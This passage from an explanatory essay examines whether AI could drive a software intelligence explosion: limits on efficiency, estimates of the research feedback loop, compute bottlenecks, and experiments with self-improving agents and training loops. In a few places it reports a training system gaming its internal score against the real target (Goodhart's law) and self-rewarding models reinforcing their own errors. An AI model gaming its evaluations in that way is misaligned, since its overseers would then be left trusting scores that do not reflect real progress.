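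Some ceilings on efficiency are known exactly. No method that sorts by comparing items can guarantee to sort a million of them in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort needs only about 20 million, so a program that switched to it would have almost no room left to improve by this measure. Nobody knows the corresponding minimum for AI research. The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to the limits of software, because that distance determines how far an explosion could go.

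Ord lists several levels at which improvement might stop. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Below that level, improvement might stop at the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks allow. Training data might contain too little about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words. Improvement might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. An AI that has been through an intelligence explosion might therefore still be far from the limits of intelligence.

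Burtsev shows how a ceiling ends self-amplification before it ends progress. In one version of his model, the difficulty of improvement grows without limit as the system approaches the ceiling. If the reproduction number starts at 2 and the strength of the feedback stays constant, the number falls to 1 halfway to the ceiling. After that, the system still improves, but each gain produces a further gain smaller than itself. A new way of building AI could raise the ceiling and restart the amplification.

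### Physical limits

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when physical limits rule out singular growth. A data centre has a maximum power supply and must remove the heat it produces. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so at room temperature one watt can erase at most about 350 billion billion bits per second. Memory and data connections also have maximum speeds, which usually impose a tighter limit than the physics of erasure. The tightest of these limits determines how much information the system can process per second.

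Their theorem assumes that the speed of improvement is at most the rate of processing multiplied by the improvement the system gets from each unit of processing. That improvement per unit may rise with the system's capability. But because the physical limits cap the rate of processing, singular growth is impossible as long as the improvement per unit rises no faster than roughly in proportion to capability. The exact condition is that an integral of the same form as Ord's is infinite.

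If the improvement per unit of processing rises faster than that, for example as A^1.5, the theorem doesn't apply, and a limit on power does not rule out singular growth in the model. This case matters most for recursive self-improvement through software. The equation Ord derives from Jones already holds compute fixed and still gives singular growth when λ exceeds β. A fixed power supply limits how fast the computers run, but the argument for an explosion is that AI will get more out of the same computers. Ruling out such an explosion also requires a limit on efficiency, such as the minimum number of comparisons needed for sorting.

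Jafari and colleagues also propose a test that a company could run on its own data. The company would estimate the growth exponent by measuring how the speed of improvement changes as capability rises. An exponent reliably above 1 would be a warning of runaway growth. If the data do not show this over a long period, and the physical limits meet the theorem's conditions, the company could certify that runaway growth will not occur.

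The warning is more useful than the certificate, because noisy data may fail to show an exponent above 1 even when the true exponent is 1.1. The proposed scale also has a maximum, so capability measured on it could never go to infinity, whatever happened to the AI. This is because the scale measures how close a model's errors have come to the lowest possible level.

Ord points out that whether growth is singular depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but a company can only measure the levels its systems have already reached. The exponent may later rise above 1 or fall below it, so measurements can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of f(A). He still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how the exponent has been changing and how much shorter the rounds could become. He suggests that governments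 might require AI companies to report their generation times.

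## Whether research and compute yield enough to compound

With a fixed supply of compute, AI's gains compound only if the returns ratio is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. If a field has advanced steadily, we can estimate this ratio from its past progress by dividing the growth rate of its efficiency by the growth rate of its research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, the ratio is 2.

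### Harder ideas and high returns

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced, in particular American industries and in the whole economy. In their best-known case, computer chips, the research needed for each doubling rose about eighteenfold, the figure Thorstad uses against Bostrom. For the whole economy, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth produced per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

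The returns ratio can stay above 1 even when research productivity falls. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of research went with about five doublings of transistors, a ratio of 5. Although ideas for better chips had become much harder to find, the loop would have sustained itself easily if the chips could have done all the research themselves. Chip makers also drew on physics and chemistry from elsewhere, and if that outside research grew faster than their own, the true ratio is lower.

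In the economy as a whole, productivity grew far less than twofold for each doubling of research effort, so the ratio there is well below 1. Returns diminish in both cases, but gains could compound only with returns like those for chips.

### Estimates for software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) surveyed methods for estimating this ratio in *Estimating Idea Production* and applied them to software, among other things. They found that the ratio for software might be above 1. But Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the evidence is imperfect and varies from one kind of software to another. *Estimating Idea Production* and Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* both imply that software progress would slow down if a fixed number of people did all the research. It is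 still an open question whether AI labour would add enough to reverse that slowdown.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, provided that nobody deliberately slows it down. That is a judgement about uncertain evidence, and the measurements themselves show why it sits in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient. They also cite figures suggesting that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples every year. Dividing each estimate by that growth, on a logarithmic scale, gives very different ratios:

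| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If research effort had only doubled every year, every ratio in the table would be about 1.6 times as large, and the ratio for the 2.5-fold estimate would also be above 1.

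The estimates differ so much partly because nobody observes efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much a model should have improved from its extra compute and attribute the rest of its improvement to better methods. If they underestimate the compute, they give better methods too much credit. Companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so recent estimates are especially prone to this error.

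### The compute bottleneck

The ratios in the table combine people and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. Both grew quickly in the past, but an explosion driven by software alone would add a great many AI researchers without adding computers to test their ideas.

How much a shortage of computers slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far research labour can replace experiments. Above 1, the two are substitutes, so enough extra labour can make up for the shortage. Below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce eventually limits progress. Either is plausible. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But ideas eventually have to be tested in a large model, and extra research labour doesn't shorten the training run.

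Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects one automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. Suppose that labour accounts for a third of research costs, that it suddenly grows 50-fold, and that the supply of computers stays the same. In the standard formula economists use for this, research output would grow by these factors:

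| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | 50 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 38 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 3.7 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 1.3 | 11 | No limit |

Doubling the labour has much the same effect in the last four rows, and the results diverge only once labour is plentiful. A company could therefore easily miss the bottleneck while AI was still a modest help. An elasticity of 0.9 caps the increase in research output at 38-fold, which would still be extraordinary.

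Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and a company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the company raises its compute per employee by 2%. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes, from 27 observations that each covered one company in one year.

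They then changed the input to the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, because a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute as models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

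The two answers differ because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a hundred times as much. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times more. In the data, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were replacing labour with it, but if experiments were getting more expensive even relative to wages, it suggests that they could not replace experiments with labour.

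Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first relies on better data, but accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption concerns research compute, which the companies don't publish. They assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. A different but constant ratio wouldn't change their estimates. If the ratio changed over time, however, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10%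 to final training runs. The wage data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to fill many gaps from job advertisements and salary websites.

If AI can fully replace human researchers, the conditions for an explosion depend on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, software gains compound when the returns ratio is above 1, as in the simpler model. If it is exactly 1 and labour accounts for a third of research, the ratio has to be above 3. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. If they did, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

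Even then, an AI might get round the bottleneck by learning to predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size. The same computers could then run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu include such a factor in their formula but assume that it stays constant.

A company could run short of compute for training large models as well as for experiments. In the efficiency estimates above, the largest models gain more from new methods than small ones do. In the extreme case, a new method would work only in models too large for a company to train with the compute it has, so finding it would not improve the company's present models. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies kept making their models larger. A company with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for methods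 that work at that scale.

AI progress can also increase compute, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the research loop, so the two together could accelerate progress when neither could alone. The economic loop is slower, and obstacles outside the laboratory can stall it. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

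### A rough calculation for the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to put a number on the loop as a whole. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs when

returns ratio × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

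They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the returns ratio to 1, since efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 from the relation between the index and training compute, which means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For one doubling of efficiency to lead to the next, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires each point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%.

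To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, short of the 15% needed. Reaching that threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain.

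Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the staff were estimating their own productivity. The figure also describes people's work rather than research output, which rises by less when experiments take as long as before. Both errors make the loop look stronger than it is. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa reaches a lower but still substantial figure. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce implies that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% a point.

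However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues write that the feedback loops "appear to be strengthening". They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each of the first 8 points had raised research effort by 3% and each of the last 8 by 15%, research effort would still have grown almost fourfold and the average would still be close to 9%, but the loop would already have reached the threshold.

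The result is just as sensitive to the returns ratio. If training became ten times more efficient every year, the highest estimate in the earlier table, the ratio would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough.

The index has risen more slowly than that combination implies, which is a reason to doubt it. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute kept growing four- to fivefold, as it has since 2010, then with the factor of 6.5 the index should rise by about 25 points a year. It has risen by about 14. If efficiency grew threefold a year, the expected rise would be about 17 points, which is closer. Either the tenfold estimate or the factor of 6.5 is too high, or training compute has grown more slowly in recent years.

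Two of the nine economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calculation "very loose" in their note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They don't think it rules out a long and rapid acceleration. They also don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration either. AI is likely to help with some parts of training much more than others, so the kind of bottlenecks Thorstad describes could limit an acceleration to what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as making code run faster on a given chip, but some of that work has little room left for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

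AI agents also seem to run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. In the training contest METR used for its expenditure horizon, agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of computing. If this holds for research in general, running more copies of the same agent will do little to help gains compound, though a better agent might help.

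The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, so efficiency could accelerate while abilities that are harder to test, such as judgement in an unfamiliar situation, improved at their old pace. There might then be major progress in mathematics and programming but little change in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration like this more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they allow that a narrow system might discover something that improves AI at everything else too, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

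### Naam's estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In a guest post for Noahpinion in September 2026, he wrote that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger". Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15% divided by 9%).

Naam expects very fast progress and thinks AI will one day improve itself without human help, but he doubts this will cause runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. He argues that each increase in capability should speed up research less than the one before, so continued acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money. He also cites OpenAI's records of its own research, in which its models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Fully automatic research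 would require them to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a shortfall as large as Naam's if AI helps researchers less than Anthropic's staff believe. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is roughly 2% to 4% per point, which means the loop would have to be about four to seven times stronger. Naam did not make this calculation, and not everyone in the survey was an AI researcher. But it shows that the two estimates could differ mainly because of how much AI helps researchers, which nobody has measured well.

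The three factors in the formula multiply, so doubling any one of them halves the shortfall. If the returns ratio were 2 instead of 1, a loop that had seemed five to ten times too weak would be 2.5 to 5 times too weak. Doubling the reported productivity gain has a smaller effect when the gain is already large. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compared with about 13% for an eightfold gain, which would still fall just short of the threshold.

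OpenAI's task records alone don't establish how strong the loop is, because a model that needs help with one short task in seven could still make a researcher several times faster if the researcher can spot the failures quickly. The records are stronger evidence against the idea that AI could soon do without the researcher.

Noahpinion was still covering the debate in November. By then Naam had written a second post, arguing that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agreed with much of his case. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each further unit of it required more resources, and they concluded from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As the chip figures show, this makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

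Patel, by contrast, thinks AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics and programming at which AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, because it also has answers that AI can check and practise on. If he is right, the 2026 productivity figures are a poor guide to what comes next, and the effect of capability on research could jump. But Patel's fiftyfold researcher would still need computers for experiments, and with an elasticity of 0.5 the extra work would raise research output by only half. Naam had also seen no acceleration that would suggest a runaway loop, although METR, in a report on Anthropic, attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI.

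### The measurement that would help most

Neither Naam nor Cunningham and colleagues think the loop sustains itself yet. They disagree about how close it is to doing so, and the answer depends mostly on the middle factor of the formula, the effect of capability on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence about its value. They would also like AI companies to publish how fast their training is becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Those figures would narrow the estimates of the returns ratio, but even an exact ratio would not be enough to calculate the strength of the loop without the middle factor.

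A company could measure the missing effect with a randomised trial. It would give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, keep headcount and experiment compute equal, and compare how much training compute each team's discoveries saved. A one-point difference between the models would be too small to detect, since the teams themselves would differ by more than 15%. But Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points more than Opus 4.5. If the returns ratio is 1, teams with a model 5 points better would need to do about twice as much effective research for the loop to sustain itself. A moderate number of teams should be enough to detect a difference that large.

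Such a trial would also address part of the dispute about compute. If the better model produced more ideas than the teams could test, their results would improve only slightly, so the measurement would reflect the bottleneck without anyone estimating the elasticity first. The company would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, because the effect may be rising and a bottleneck that hardly matters when AI doubles the available labour could matter a great deal when AI multiplies it by 50.

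## What self-improving programs have done in experiments

Researchers can test whether a program gets better at improving itself by running it twice. In one run, each improved version makes the next round of changes, and in the other, the original version makes all of them. If both runs reach the same score, the program got better only at its task. If the run with the improved versions scores higher, the program also got better at improving itself. This is a small version of a randomised trial, which would be slow and expensive to run inside an AI company.

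### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Nobody can prove this for an agent built on a language model, since a new tool may help one model and hinder another. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change on programming tasks instead.

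The agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The starting agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but weak agents have a chance too.
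2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the most promising agents go on to as many as 200 tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The new code included a tool for editing part of a file and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best one.

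Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system raised its SWE-bench score by 30 points. When the original agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points, so recursion accounts for only 11 of the 30. But those 11 points are evidence that the agent got better at improving itself. About 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made the changes.

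These figures give a rough estimate of 0.4 for the loop gain. The full system gained about 1.6 times as much as the version with a fixed improver on SWE-bench and 1.7 times as much on Polyglot, which is close to the ratio that a loop gain of 0.4 would eventually produce. The true loop gain could be quite different, because a percentage point does not represent the same improvement at every score and 80 rounds may be too few for the whole effect to appear. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that this loop was near the threshold of 1.

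The archive mattered even more than the recursion. When the system always built on its latest agent, a bad edit left a worse agent to make the next edit, and the score hardly changed. The full system could return to older agents and could also keep building on agents that scored lower than their parents. Twice in the best agent's line of descent, such an agent led to better ones later.

The best agent's score may be inflated because the system chose that agent partly by its results on the same tasks that produced the final score, which favours agents that did well by chance. On the full Polyglot test, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 38% on a subset of it, while the starting agent scored 14.2%. The Polyglot comparison with a fixed improver used 50 tasks, so the ten-point difference is only five tasks. However, three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% and varied little.

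Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model it had evolved with, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent. The same agent also scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot. However, when Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent and the starting agent on Claude models, the best agent scored barely a point higher. Some of its new code may have suited only the model it evolved with.

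The improvements last because they stay in the code, but the agent could not change its language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents. Its ideas for changes came from o1, which was no better at diagnosing failures in round 80 than in round 1. The experiment therefore shows an agent getting better at carrying out changes to itself, but gives little evidence about whether it could get better at thinking of them. Whether a longer run would have brought further gains is an open question.

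### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, improves other programs instead of its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares its method to natural selection. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, a scoring program rates the results, and the cycle repeats with the best. A programmer still sets up the search by supplying instructions, an example program and the scoring program, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to encryption code.

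*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, circuit design and routines for multiplying matrices. Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, so the faster routines sped up part of the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. Chen and colleagues call this the clearest existing example of AI output "compounding into AI development".

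"Compounding" may be too strong a word, because a faster routine gives the same answers sooner and doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement. It could help indirectly if the company uses the saved computing time to build a better model that writes better programs. The direct savings from improving one routine shrink with each version. Suppose a routine takes 20% of training time and each new version needs a quarter less time than the last. The first version saves 5% of the original training time, the next 3.75% and the one after that 2.8%. The total can't exceed 20%, so larger savings depend on AlphaEvolve finding other things to improve.

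### Later systems

Several later systems can change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can change its own procedure for making changes, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in more than one field. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two others. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine considers an agent's whole lineage when choosing which agents to develop, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be promising if its descendants do well.

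Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator evolves along with the agents. A fixed test eventually stops distinguishing between good agents, so a system that keeps improving will need new tests. But scores from different tests are hard to compare, so someone has to run old and new agents on the same test to measure progress.

Perhaps the strongest result of 2026 comes from A-Evolve-Training, an AI system that changed a model's weights. Chen and colleagues report that it ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks. It proposed changes to the data and training method, started the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human help. After four rounds, the model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

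Partway through the experiment, the system's internal test score kept reaching record highs while the result on the outside target stayed the same, an example of Goodhart's law in practice. Because the system had an outside result to compare with, it could detect the gap, and it began to count a very high internal score against a candidate. People had also chosen the objective and the range of changes it could try. The experiment shows how much training work an AI system can do alone, but not whether the resulting model would do that work any better.

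### Training on a model's own output

The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues covers 1,250 papers. The largest group, with 393, concerns systems that improve while in use, for example by revising a draft or saving notes for later tasks. Another 340 deal with training, 318 with evaluators, 139 with automated research, and 60 with theory, limits and safety. These numbers partly reflect how the researchers searched. They began with 871 papers on seven topics, then added 379 in areas where they had found too few. About one in seven of the added papers was off topic. A program did most of the sorting, and one person corrected it.

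Chen and colleagues' ranking of evaluators suggests that self-improvement works best where a machine can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. In one experiment they cite, language models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

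A revised draft helps only with the task at hand. To make a gain last, developers can train the model on its own output. In a method called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning for many problems whose answers are known. The developers keep the attempts that reach the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat. The model generates its own training data, but selecting that data requires an answer key. One weakness is that this selection also keeps attempts that reached the right answer by luck, despite bad reasoning.

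In other methods, such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model also writes the problems. One part of the system sets problems that are just hard enough for another part to learn from. This works well if a program can check the solutions. But the problem-setter may settle into a narrow range of problems that earn it rewards, leaving the other part little to learn.

With self-assigned rewards, training doesn't need an answer key either. The model grades its own answers, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. This loop is recursive in a strict sense, because the successor may also be a better judge. Chen and colleagues warn that the loop can also confirm the model's errors, and may reward mistakes most strongly where the model is most confident.

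Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times and receives a reward for whichever answer it gives most often. On 60 of the questions, seven of the ten answers are right. On the other 40, seven of the ten give the same wrong answer and three are right. Its overall accuracy is 54%. If a round of training raises each majority from seven to nine, accuracy rises to 58%. Further rounds bring it closer to 60% but never beyond, unless learning from one question helps with others. Meanwhile, the model becomes more certain of its wrong answers to the other 40 questions and almost stops giving the right ones.

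Chen and colleagues describe a method that improved a model's mathematics, science and programming by having it filter its own solutions, without an answer key. A model that is right more often than not can improve by becoming more consistent. Such training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has, in which case the gains will run out.

Reliable checks do not guarantee steady progress either. In one study of models learning to program, every reward depended on real tests, but the success rate still rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero.

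The loops differ in what they leave behind:

| Loop | What changes | What evaluates the change | How long the gain lasts | Does it get better at improving itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a draft | One answer | The model, a test or a tool | Until the task ends | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Programming tests | As long as the code is in use | Yes, to some extent |
| AlphaEvolve | Other programs | A scoring program from the user | As long as the code is in use | Only through better future models |
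| A-Evolve-Training | A model's weights | Internal tests and an outside target | Until later training undoes it | Unknown |
| Training on checked answers | The model's weights | An answer key or tests | Until later training undoes it | Possibly, if the skill helps with training |
| Self-assigned rewards | The model's weights | The same model | Until later training undoes it | Possibly, but its errors can grow too |

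Chen and colleagues also distinguish "recursively" from "unboundedly" self-improving programs. They cite a proof that a program cannot reach a higher level of computability by rewriting itself a finite number of times. For example, no such series of rewrites will let it solve Turing's halting problem for every program. The distinction is sound, but this limit has little bearing on an intelligence explosion, because a present-day model and one that vastly outperformed every human scientist could both be ordinary programs on the same level.

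### Zenil's result

A more relevant limit concerns models that learn only from themselves. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a successor whose only goal is to imitate the old model's output. Call the old model's probabilities Q and the successor's R. The successor's average error in training is

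H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and it does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor differs from the old model, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Imperfect training will produce a different successor, but nothing makes that difference an improvement.

In practice, a successor is trained on only a limited sample of the old model's output, so variety is lost. Suppose each model learns from 100 answers by the previous one and copies their frequencies exactly. An answer that the first model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, and if it is absent, no later model will give it. By Zenil and colleagues' measure of diversity, the models lose an average of 1% of their remaining variety per round, or half of it in about 69 rounds.

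Outside information can prevent this, even if its share of each round shrinks towards zero. In a model without sampling errors, suppose outside data makes up half of the first update, a third of the next, then a quarter, and so on. After 99 updates, only a hundredth of the original error remains, and it keeps falling. If the outside shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error approaches zero only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. Chen and colleagues report a stronger claim by Zenil, that a system degenerates if the share of outside information shrinks to zero. The revised paper withdraws that claim as too strong.

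The impossibility result thus assumes that imitation is the only goal and that nothing from outside corrects the model. Most of the loops described here do not fit these assumptions, because their output is checked against something outside the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs programs against tests, AlphaEvolve uses a scoring program, and STaR has an answer key. Zenil and colleagues accept that tests, proof checkers, measurements and experiments count as outside correction, even if the model writes all the training data itself. The result also does not apply to chess programs that learn by playing against themselves, because the rules determine who wins.

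A model trained on rewards it assigns itself does more than imitate itself, so the proof doesn't apply directly. But its judgements add no new information about the world, and can only make better use of what the model has already learned.

The title of the paper by Zenil and colleagues says that self-improvement and a singularity are "not near without symbolic model synthesis". They define the term broadly, to include any system, even a neural network, that builds explicit programs, equations or theories and tests them. They write that leading companies have begun to build such systems. Their more serious challenge to a long-running self-improvement loop is that the tests must improve as well. A chess program can use the same rules forever, but a system doing open-ended science has to work out what to measure and which results to trust.

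### Agents on unpublished research questions

A reliable check is hardest to find in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked people who already knew the subject to judge the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

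For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate computing power for experiments, and access to the web. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It could not look up the answer, because the original paper was not yet public. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on changing data a 1. The rejections were not due to a lack of practical skill. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The authors thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. A search of the records found no sign that the agents had faked results to get a better review, and the agents dropped attractive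 claims when the evidence contradicted them.

The agents struggled after their early hypotheses failed. They had tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, and they gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent tried a few ways to detect changes in data and concluded that no method of that kind would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers were hard to read and exceeded the page limit. Each agent had spent less than half of its $3,000.

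The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of designing better experiments. A reviewer that can recognise good research could serve as the evaluator in a training loop, but these results don't show that this one can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

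Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the model or its software had caused the problems. This agent did find a real data set to work with, but it had most of the same problems. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. Even if agents succeeded on half of such questions, they would fail on both of two chosen at random a quarter of the time. The low scores and the similar failures in the repeat run make the result more convincing. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents also had only six days, while the original work took months, although they left time and money unused. Some members of the research team disclose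 that they doubted before the study that runaway self-improvement was near.

Other AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who did not know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider such successes weak evidence. Two committees judging the same NeurIPS papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted.

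The same agents might do far better on tasks with a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human results on tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model. They do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is raising scores like these and how much is open-ended research. The more of that work has a clear score, the less the failures in their study would hold back an improvement loop.

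## What has been measured inside AI companies

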